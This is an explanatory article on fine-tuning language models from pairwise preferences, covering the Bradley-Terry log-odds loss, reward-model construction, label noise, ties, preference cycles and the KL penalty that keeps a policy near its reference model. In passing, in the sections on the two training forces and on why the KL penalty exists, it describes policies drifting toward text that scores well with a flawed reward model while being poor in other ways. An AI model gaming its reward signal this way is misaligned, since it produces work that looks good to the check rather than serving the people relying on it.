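# Log-odds loss and KL regularisation in fine-tuning language models on pairwise preferences

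## Preference pairs, reference models and the two forces in training

In preference fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have a person or another model mark the better of the two, and train the language model to make responses of the preferred kind more probable. This stage follows pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and usually also a shorter round of training in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Most methods use a logistic loss, also known as a log-odds loss, to turn the marked pairs into a training signal. They also use a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the model close to what it was at the start of the stage.

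### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and whatever the response contains so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y|x). Researchers nearly always work with its logarithm, because the logarithm turns a long product into a sum over the T tokens:

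log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.1. Its natural log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30 nats. A more realistic response of 200 tokens, averaging −0.5 nats each, has a log-probability of −100 nats, or a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Such small probabilities are normal because an answer can be worded in very many ways. Training methods therefore compare log-probabilities with one another. A rise of 0.69 nats doubles a response's probability, whatever its starting value.

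The symbol π comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is a whole response, so the policy is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the reference model

A pretrained model continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (2026), illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with old headlines and calendar facts, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

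Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that work. Developers write or gather example responses and train the model to raise their log-probability, token by token, as in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this step for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Tülu 3 used about a million examples.

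Imitation is a limited way to teach a model quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the imitation loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms, and that it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. The InstructGPT team found a related gap between likelihood and quality. Judged by loss on held-out examples, their SFT models were overfitting after one pass through the data, but further passes improved people's ratings of the responses, and the team trained for sixteen.

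SFT produces a policy that answers in the right format but gives both good and bad responses. Developers normally make two copies of it. They keep training one and freeze the other as the reference model, written π_ref. The two start out identical, so any later difference between them comes from preference training.

### How developers collect preference pairs

In the basic procedure, the SFT model generates two responses to a prompt and a labeller picks the better one. The resulting preference pair contains the prompt x, the chosen response y_w (w for winner) and the rejected response y_l (l for loser). This procedure has many variations. Stiennon and colleagues, who worked on summaries of Reddit posts, mixed responses from several versions of their model with summaries by the original posters, and released 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four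 and nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt instead of one.

Developers ask people to compare answers rather than score them out of ten partly because people struggle to give consistent absolute scores, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found in early experiments. Its tests on synthetic tasks also showed comparisons to be almost as useful as scores. Another advantage, Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, is that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Some labelling interfaces do ask how much better the winner is (Anthropic used an eight-point scale for early versions of Claude), but developers mostly reduce the answer to chosen and rejected before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

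People often disagree about these choices. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the researchers on the summarisation project agreed 73% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues tried their own task, picking the best of four texts, they agreed in about 60% of cases, against 25% for random guessing. Carelessness explains only part of this, since two similar responses may have no correct order. If we assume for simplicity that all the InstructGPT pairs were equally hard and the labellers judged independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller picked the more popular response about 84% of the time. In a dataset with one label per pair, the entry is the same whether 55% or 99% of readers would have made that choice.

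Lambert reports in the chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that most popular datasets now use a strong model to label preferences by rating other models' outputs. The teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, instead labelled responses by the size of the model that wrote them. They took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. For some instructions, a few lines of code can label the responses, for example by checking that a response is all in lower case.

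These pairs are offline data, because the responses existed before training began. On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the model being trained. The term "on-policy" is used more loosely in practice, and Lambert notes in the RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* that writers on preference tuning also apply it to samples from the SFT model.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic function

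If one response beats another with probability p, the odds in its favour are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio.

| Probability of winning | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds back to a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(2.2) is 0.9. Log-odds are convenient for training because a neural network can output any real number, and every real number is a valid log-odds. Each additional point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The 84% from the agreement calculation corresponds to log-odds of 1.6.

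Going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 to the log-odds, going from 99% to 99.9% adds another 2.3, and no finite log-odds value corresponds to 100%. If a label names only the winner, a training method that takes it literally treats that response's probability of winning as 100%.

### KL divergence and its direction

The KL divergence of the tuned policy from the reference model is

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

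where the sum runs over all possible responses. Put differently, it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each 50%, and training moves the policy to 90% for A and 10% for B. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. The order matters, because exchanging the two distributions gives 0.511 nats. The penalty in preference training uses the first order, which averages over the tuned policy's responses. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls this the reverse KL and shows that SFT minimises the forward KL, which averages over the example data.

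The direction of the KL divergence determines which changes to the policy it penalises most. If the policy in the example moves on to 99% for A, the reverse KL rises to 0.637 nats, and the log-odds of A against B rise from 2.2 to 4.6. If the policy abandons B altogether, the log-odds become infinite, but the reverse KL reaches only log 2, or 0.693 nats. The forward KL would be infinite in that case. Reverse KL penalises the policy much more for taking up a response that the reference model hardly ever produces. If π_ref gives B a probability of one in a million and the tuned policy gives it one in two, the reverse KL is 6.2 nats.

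The same arithmetic holds for long responses. If a policy stops producing responses that account for half of the reference model's probability, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.693 nats. If it puts all its probability on the single 200-token response from earlier, which has a reference log-probability of −100, the divergence is 100 nats.

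The sum over all responses is infeasible to compute for a real model, so developers sample responses from the tuned policy, add up each response's token log-probabilities under both models, and average the difference. This requires fresh samples from the model in training, which a fixed set of preference pairs does not provide.

### Two forces, and the methods that balance them

Preference training has to balance the labels against the reference model. The labels pull the policy towards higher log-odds for the response raters chose, and a single label sets no limit on how much higher. The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards π_ref, with a strength that developers set through a coefficient β. If β is too large, the model stays roughly as it was after SFT, but if β is too small, it can drift into text that satisfies the training signal and is poor in other ways. Ziegler and colleagues had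 labellers judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles each force in a separate step. After SFT, developers use the preference pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. The policy then generates responses to further prompts. Developers score these with the reward model, subtract the KL penalty, and adjust the policy to raise the result. Training InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, which needed no new human labels.

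The reward model is based on a method for inferring scores from paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same problem in the 1920s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. People compared clips one or two seconds long, and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Ziegler's team brought the approach to language models in 2019 and added a KL penalty taken from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. In the summarisation project a year later, readers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. InstructGPT extended the approach to general instructions in 2022, and its labellers preferred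 a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model and trained the policy directly on the pairs. Developers of Llama 3 and Tülu 3, among others, adopted this method, known as DPO.

Preference tuning is now one stage among several. Developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, and the KL penalty now has a smaller role there. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, among those whose training recipes omit it. He attributes the change to answer-checking programs being much harder to exploit than a reward model fitted to preferences.

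## From preference labels to a log-odds loss

Training on preference pairs requires a loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions get closer to the labels. The usual loss follows from the assumption that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), called its reward, and that raters tend to pick the response with the higher reward. They do so more reliably when the gap between the two rewards is larger.

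### Deriving the loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a strength of e^r and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r₁) turns this into 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is the logistic function σ(r₁ − r₂). The log-odds that y₁ wins are therefore r₁ − r₂. A gap of 1 gives y₁ a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, gives it a 90% chance.

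Now take a dataset of N pairs and suppose that raters labelled them independently. The probability of getting exactly these labels, known as their likelihood, is the product of σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all the pairs. Good rewards make the observed labels probable, so developers look for the rewards that maximise this product. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign (so that the best rewards give the lowest value) and averaging over the pairs gives the log-odds loss:

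L(r) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Ordinary logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Here the outcome is whether the first response won, and the features are the differences between the two responses. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), by 1973 statisticians had a version that used a weighted sum of features. Reward models replace the weighted sum with a neural network.

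### How strongly each pair affects training

Write d for the margin, the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The gradient of one pair's loss is

−(1 − σ(d)) · ∇(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's. The weight 1 − σ(d) is the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being preferred.

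| Margin d | Predicted chance that the chosen response wins | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 10% | 2.303 | 0.900 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A pair that the model orders wrongly by a log-odds margin of 2.2 gets nine times as much weight in the gradient as a pair that it orders correctly by the same margin. Wrongly ordered pairs therefore dominate the gradient, and pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little. The weight never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin even on correctly ordered pairs.

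The gap stops growing only if some labels favour the other response. Suppose 100 raters judge the same two responses and 90 of them choose A. Each of the 90 labels widens the gap with weight 1 − σ(d), and each of the other ten narrows it with weight σ(d). The two effects balance when 90 × (1 − σ(d)) = 10 × σ(d), which gives σ(d) = 0.9 and a gap of about 2.2. If all 100 raters choose A, the best gap is infinite, which later causes a problem for the KL penalty.

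In the gradient, the weight multiplies ∇(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is small when the network represents the two responses in nearly the same way, because the gradients of their rewards almost cancel. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, grouped pairs with nearly equal weights and found that the gradient still grew with the distance between the two representations. In RewardBench, a set of labelled pairs for testing reward models, the reasoning pairs, where a correct program and a broken one may differ in a single line, had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

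To correct for this, Xie and colleagues divided each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average. A reward model built on Google's Gemma 2B then ordered 80.7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, up from 75.4%, and one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B improved from 71.7% to 76.9%. The average over all categories rose by less than two points for both models. So wrongly ordered pairs dominate among pairs of similar distance, but a pair that differs by a subtle error can stay wrongly ordered for a long time because its updates are weak.

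### Building and normalising a reward model

A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a different last layer. Developers remove the layer that produces next-token probabilities from an internal vector h, and attach a linear layer, the scalar head, which turns the vector at the end of the response into one number:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

During training, the network scores the chosen and rejected responses separately with the same weights, and the loss uses the difference between the two scores. After training, the network can score a single response.

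Ziegler and colleagues initialised the reward model's head randomly and the rest of it from the language model, because it also has to process language. They trained for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Their labellers chose the best of four continuations, so they used the four-way version of the loss, −log[e^(r_b) / Σᵢ e^(rᵢ)], where b is the chosen continuation. With two options, this reduces to the logistic loss. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks on random resamples of their comparisons, normalised each one's output and averaged them.

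The constant b drops out when the loss subtracts one score from the other, so the labels cannot determine it. The same is true of any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt. Rewards of 2 and 1 for two answers predict a 73% preference for the first, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an amount, since they give the same probability for every comparison. Pairs of answers to the same prompt therefore provide no basis for comparing a poem that scores 3 with a proof that scores 1. The gaps between rewards for the same prompt do have a fixed scale, because doubling every reward would change the 73% to 88%.

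The comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so developers choose it. Christiano and colleagues therefore gave their rewards a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 over samples from the original language model, to keep the scale the same each time they retrained. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged, but rescaling the rewards changes the gaps, so they no longer equal log-odds. Halving every gap has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β.

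Comparisons between answers to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory allows such comparisons, and in their experiments these produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons did, especially when two answers to the same prompt were close in quality. However, their raters were existing reward models, which score answers to all prompts on one scale. Human raters would have to compare answers to very different tasks, such as a poem and a proof.

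### When one score per response is enough

For a single pair, the Bradley-Terry model can match any probability between 0 and 1. With three responses it is more restrictive, because the log-odds of A beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both log-odds are about 1, so A must beat C about 88% of the time. If raters prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages.

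Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, with probabilities p₊(y|x) and p₋(y|x). The reward is then log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)]. The recipe behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, which takes the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a small one, comes close to meeting this condition. A reward model that fitted such pairs perfectly would score a response by how much more likely the large model was to write it than the small one, so quality would affect the score only to the extent that it differs between the two models' responses. The Bradley-Terry model may fit poorly when someone edits a rejected response to produce the chosen one, because the two responses are then not independent.

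When no set of rewards fits exactly, minimising the loss gives the closest match. Pukdee and colleagues proved that it minimises the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the predicted ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The fitted rewards then depend on which comparisons the developers happened to collect. The team tested this on artificial data with 131,072 comparisons. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 points when they didn't. The latter error was only 0.6 points lower than with a quarter as many comparisons.

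### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for two equally good responses. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie and counted it as half a win for each response. The loss for such a pair, −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), is lowest at d = 0, so training on a tie brings the two rewards closer together. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people said they could not compare. Llama 3's developers left pairs with similar responses out of DPO training, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

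Two older extensions of the model give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge cannot perceive a difference below some threshold α. A response then wins with probability σ(d − α), where d is its reward minus its rival's, and whatever probability remains after both responses' chances of winning goes to a tie. Davidson proposed in 1970 that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which gives

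P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

where ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose α = ln 3 and ν = 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With those settings, a reward gap of ln 9 gives these predictions:

| Model | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | none | 10% |
| Rao-Kupper | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| Davidson | 56% | 38% | 6% |

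Davidson's version keeps the odds of a win against a loss at 9 to 1, while the Rao-Kupper version raises them to 21 to 1.

Chen and colleagues tried both versions in DPO, where the policy itself supplies the rewards. For one of their translation tasks, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst made a clear pair, and the two closest in score made a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse, but the two extended models could use them without this decline. The extended models were also better at recognising ties. On new sentences, a policy trained only on clear pairs identified 33% of the ties under the Rao-Kupper rule, while a policy trained on both kinds of pair with the Rao-Kupper loss identified 72%. However, accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%. Because a metric defined these ties,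 the experiment does not show how well the extensions handle ties that people declare.

### Cycles and raters who disagree

A single score per response also rules out cycles. If r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C), so the model cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One person can have such preferences when different qualities decide different comparisons, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives as a cause of cycles in human choices.

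Cycles can also appear when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. If the data contain each pair equally often, the log-odds loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. The reward model then predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers either response in a pair, although two of the three raters prefer the same one.

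How often this happens depends on the raters and on the number of responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. Under the assumptions of its proofs, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. However, one cycle among thousands of responses may affect very few comparisons.

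Preference labels from a language model can also look cyclic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that this can happen because the model's choices mix several orderings, each consistent on its own. One remedy is to score pairs of responses instead of single responses. The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses, computes a score s(y, y′) for each pair and requires only that s(y, y′) = −s(y′, y). This allows cycles, but leaves the policy without a single reward to maximise.

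Disagreement among raters can cause problems even when it doesn't produce a cycle. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model assumes raters disagree only because each perceives the same true reward plus a personal error. If these errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the chance that a random rater prefers y₁ is exactly σ(r₁ − r₂). Normally distributed errors give a similar model, which Thurstone proposed in 1927.

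Raters may want different things. If half of them rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if the raters had no preferences and chose at random. In both cases, the three responses get equal fitted rewards. A complete ranking from each rater would distinguish the two cases, because B never comes first when the raters are divided but comes first a third of the time when they choose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports the general result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of rater, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Fitting the log-odds loss to a divided population produces a single reward that does not record the division.

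### Wrong labels, and whether only the order matters

The log-odds loss handles mistaken labels badly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors become very rare as the reward gap d grows, so a mistaken label on an easy pair counts as strong evidence against the model's rewards and gets a gradient weight close to 1. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison is. The predicted probability is then 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), which stays between 5% and 95%. When the model scores the rejected response 4.6 higher than the preferred one, this assumption lowers the gradient weight from 0.99 to about 0.15.

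Xie and colleagues tested label smoothing, which treats each labelled win as slightly less than certain, on two models. Average RewardBench accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.0% for Gemma 2B and from 75.2% to 74.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. They also tried subtracting a rating of how much better the winner was from the margin inside the loss, so that clearer wins need wider gaps. This lowered accuracy by about a point for both models. They suspect overfitting to noisy ratings.

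Sun and colleagues question whether reward models need accurate probabilities. In best-of-N sampling, a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. The researchers therefore tried a simpler method that ignores the pairing. They trained a classifier to predict from a single response whether it was a winner or a loser, and used the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

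They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, simulated raters and a range of error rates. The Bradley-Terry reward models picked better responses when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did when the error rate was higher. Human labels probably have an error rate above 10%, given that pairs of InstructGPT labellers disagreed more than a quarter of the time. But the simulated raters made their errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, more often on close pairs and with logistic probabilities. The classifiers' advantage therefore came from learning more from limited, noisy data, and the experiment did not test how the methods compare when the assumption is false.

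The sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter, not only their order, because RLHF subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The size of each gap determines how far the policy should move from the reference model. Stretching some gaps and shrinking others can therefore change which policy is best, even when the order stays the same.

### From training pairs to new responses

In most preference datasets, each response appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models had played more than 26,000 matches each on average. With that many matches, the Bradley-Terry model can estimate each chatbot's strength directly. A reward model must instead estimate a response's score from its similarity to other responses. Sun and colleagues proved that this can work for responses like those in the training data. With enough comparisons and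 a sufficiently smooth true reward, a network's estimates of the differences in reward between responses converge to the true differences.

An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues shows how much that condition matters. They trained four linear scalar heads on frozen representations from Llama 3.1 8B, each using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The head trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82.2% of the test pairs correctly. Training on SHP gave 78.4%, and training on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, two datasets that emphasise safety, gave 74.8% and 74.0%.

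The team explains the ranking by the typical size of the reward gaps, since a small error cannot reverse a wide gap, and by connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. SHP had the best connectivity and the smallest gaps, while UltraFeedback had the widest gaps and fairly good connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish the relationship, and the two weakest do not fit it neatly. PKU-SafeRLHF had a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly smaller gaps, yet its accuracy was slightly higher.

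Small changes to familiar text can make a reward model's scores less accurate. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on transformed versions of benchmark inputs, and proposes training them to give similar scores to an input and its paraphrase. Models trained this way were also more robust to kinds of change not seen in training, and produced better outputs when used to align a language model. This weakness matters more in RLHF than in an ordinary classifier, because RLHF pushes the policy towards responses with high scores, including those whose scores are wrong.

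## How the KL penalty holds the policy near the reference model

If developers train the policy only to maximise the reward model's score, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It would happen even with a perfect reward model, because putting any probability on the second-best response lowers the average reward. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward alone made the text less fluent and less varied.

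Real reward models also make mistakes, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a KL penalty. Raters mostly compared responses from the SFT model or its relatives, so the reward model's scores are most reliable for such text. A policy that stays near the SFT model keeps producing similar text and retains much of the fluency and variety that the reward model may not measure.

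### The objective and its solution

For a prompt x, the policy should maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E averages over responses y drawn from π. The coefficient β acts as a price. Moving one nat further from the reference model is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than β.

The policy that maximises J is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, take the reference model, multiply each response's probability by e^(r/β), and rescale.

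To prove this, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The penalty is the average of β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Subtracting it from the average reward cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

β log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* maximises J. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result from the Gibbs variational principle from statistical physics.

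Comparing two responses removes Z(x):

log[π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)] = log[π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] + (r₁ − r₂)/β

At β = 1, the best policy, π*, adds the raters' log-odds, r₁ − r₂, to those of the reference model. At β = 0.1, it adds ten times r₁ − r₂. π* depends only on differences between rewards, so the amount c(x) that preference labels leave undetermined has no effect on it.

Developers can't apply the formula directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Cohen and colleagues show that generating from π* one token at a time would mean multiplying the reference probability of each candidate token by the average of e^(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. Estimating that average for every candidate would take a huge number of samples, so developers use gradient steps to move the policy towards π* instead.

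### A prompt with three responses

Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| π* at β = 10 | 0.671 | 0.212 | 0.117 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| π* at β = 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
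| π* at β = 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the three products are 0.7 × 1 = 0.700, 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They add up to Z = 1.983, and dividing each product by Z gives the probabilities in the table. C ends up only slightly more probable than A, despite a reward 2 points higher, because its probability under the reference model was a seventh of A's.

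The objective J for this policy is 1.02 − 0.34 = 0.68, compared with 0.40 for the reference model. Always answering C would give 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, which is worse than not training. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the same 2.30 nats is only 0.23, so the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on C.

If a fourth response, D, has a reward of 100 but a reference probability of zero, the best policy gives it a probability of zero at every β, because e^(100/β) multiplies zero. A real language model gives every token a probability above zero, as Cohen and colleagues note, so a large enough reward could make any response likely. For some responses, though, the reward needed is impractically large. If two responses have reference log-probabilities of −100 and −150, the second needs a reward 50β higher for the best policy to make them equally likely. At β = 0.1 that gap is 5, which corresponds to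 raters preferring the second response 99.3% of the time. At β = 1 the gap is 50, far larger than raters' labels could establish.

### What each direction of KL tolerates

Developers could have penalised the forward KL, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the best policy in that case as β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three responses, the two penalties lead to these policies:

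| β | Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reverse KL | 0.671 | 0.212 | 0.117 |
| 10 | Forward KL | 0.670 | 0.212 | 0.118 |
| 1 | Reverse KL | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |
| 1 | Forward KL | 0.319 | 0.167 | 0.514 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.945 |

The direction of the KL makes little difference when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, the forward KL still leaves 3.5% of the probability on A, while the reverse KL leaves almost none.

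The forward KL penalises new responses much less than the reverse KL does. If D has a reward of 3 and, again, a reference probability of zero, the best policy under a forward penalty with β = 1 puts 57% of its probability on D. The reverse KL would be infinite for that policy. If the main danger is that the policy will find strange text that the reward model scores too highly, the reverse KL is safer, though it allows the policy to lose some variety.

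The reverse KL is also more convenient because it averages over the policy's own responses, which training generates anyway, whereas the forward KL averages over the reference model's responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, say this is why RLHF rarely uses the forward direction.

The proof above also showed that maximising J means minimising D_KL(π ‖ π*), another reverse KL. The direction of the KL changes the best policy only if the network can't represent π* exactly. In that case, the reverse KL favours covering some of π*'s likely responses over spreading probability onto responses that π* avoids. The forward KL would favour covering all of π*'s likely responses, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that minimising it requires samples from π*, which are not available. Korbak and colleagues describe one approximation, Generative Distributional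 Control, which minimises the forward KL with results comparable to those of KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

### The objective as Bayesian updating

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence, then rescales the result to get a posterior distribution. The formula for π* has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood, which makes π* the posterior.

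e^(r/β) can be a probability only if no reward is above zero. Subtracting 2 from each reward in the example satisfies this without changing π*. At β = 1, the likelihoods of A, B and C are then 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying them by the prior and rescaling again gives 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373. One can read the likelihood as the probability that a response would pass some test of acceptability. If the reward is 0 for acceptable responses and −∞ for the rest, π* gives the unacceptable ones zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the others.

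Korbak and colleagues also derive the objective from this starting point. With β = 1, the log-probability that a response drawn from the prior passes the test is at least E[r] − D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), for any policy π. This lower bound is the training objective, and raising it to bring π closer to the posterior is called variational inference.

This reading separates choosing a target distribution from training the model to match it. A tuned model can behave badly because the reward and β define a bad π*, or because training never got close to a good one, and these faults need different remedies. The reading also connects training to methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. For example, generating responses from the reference model and discarding unacceptable ones samples from the same kind of posterior.

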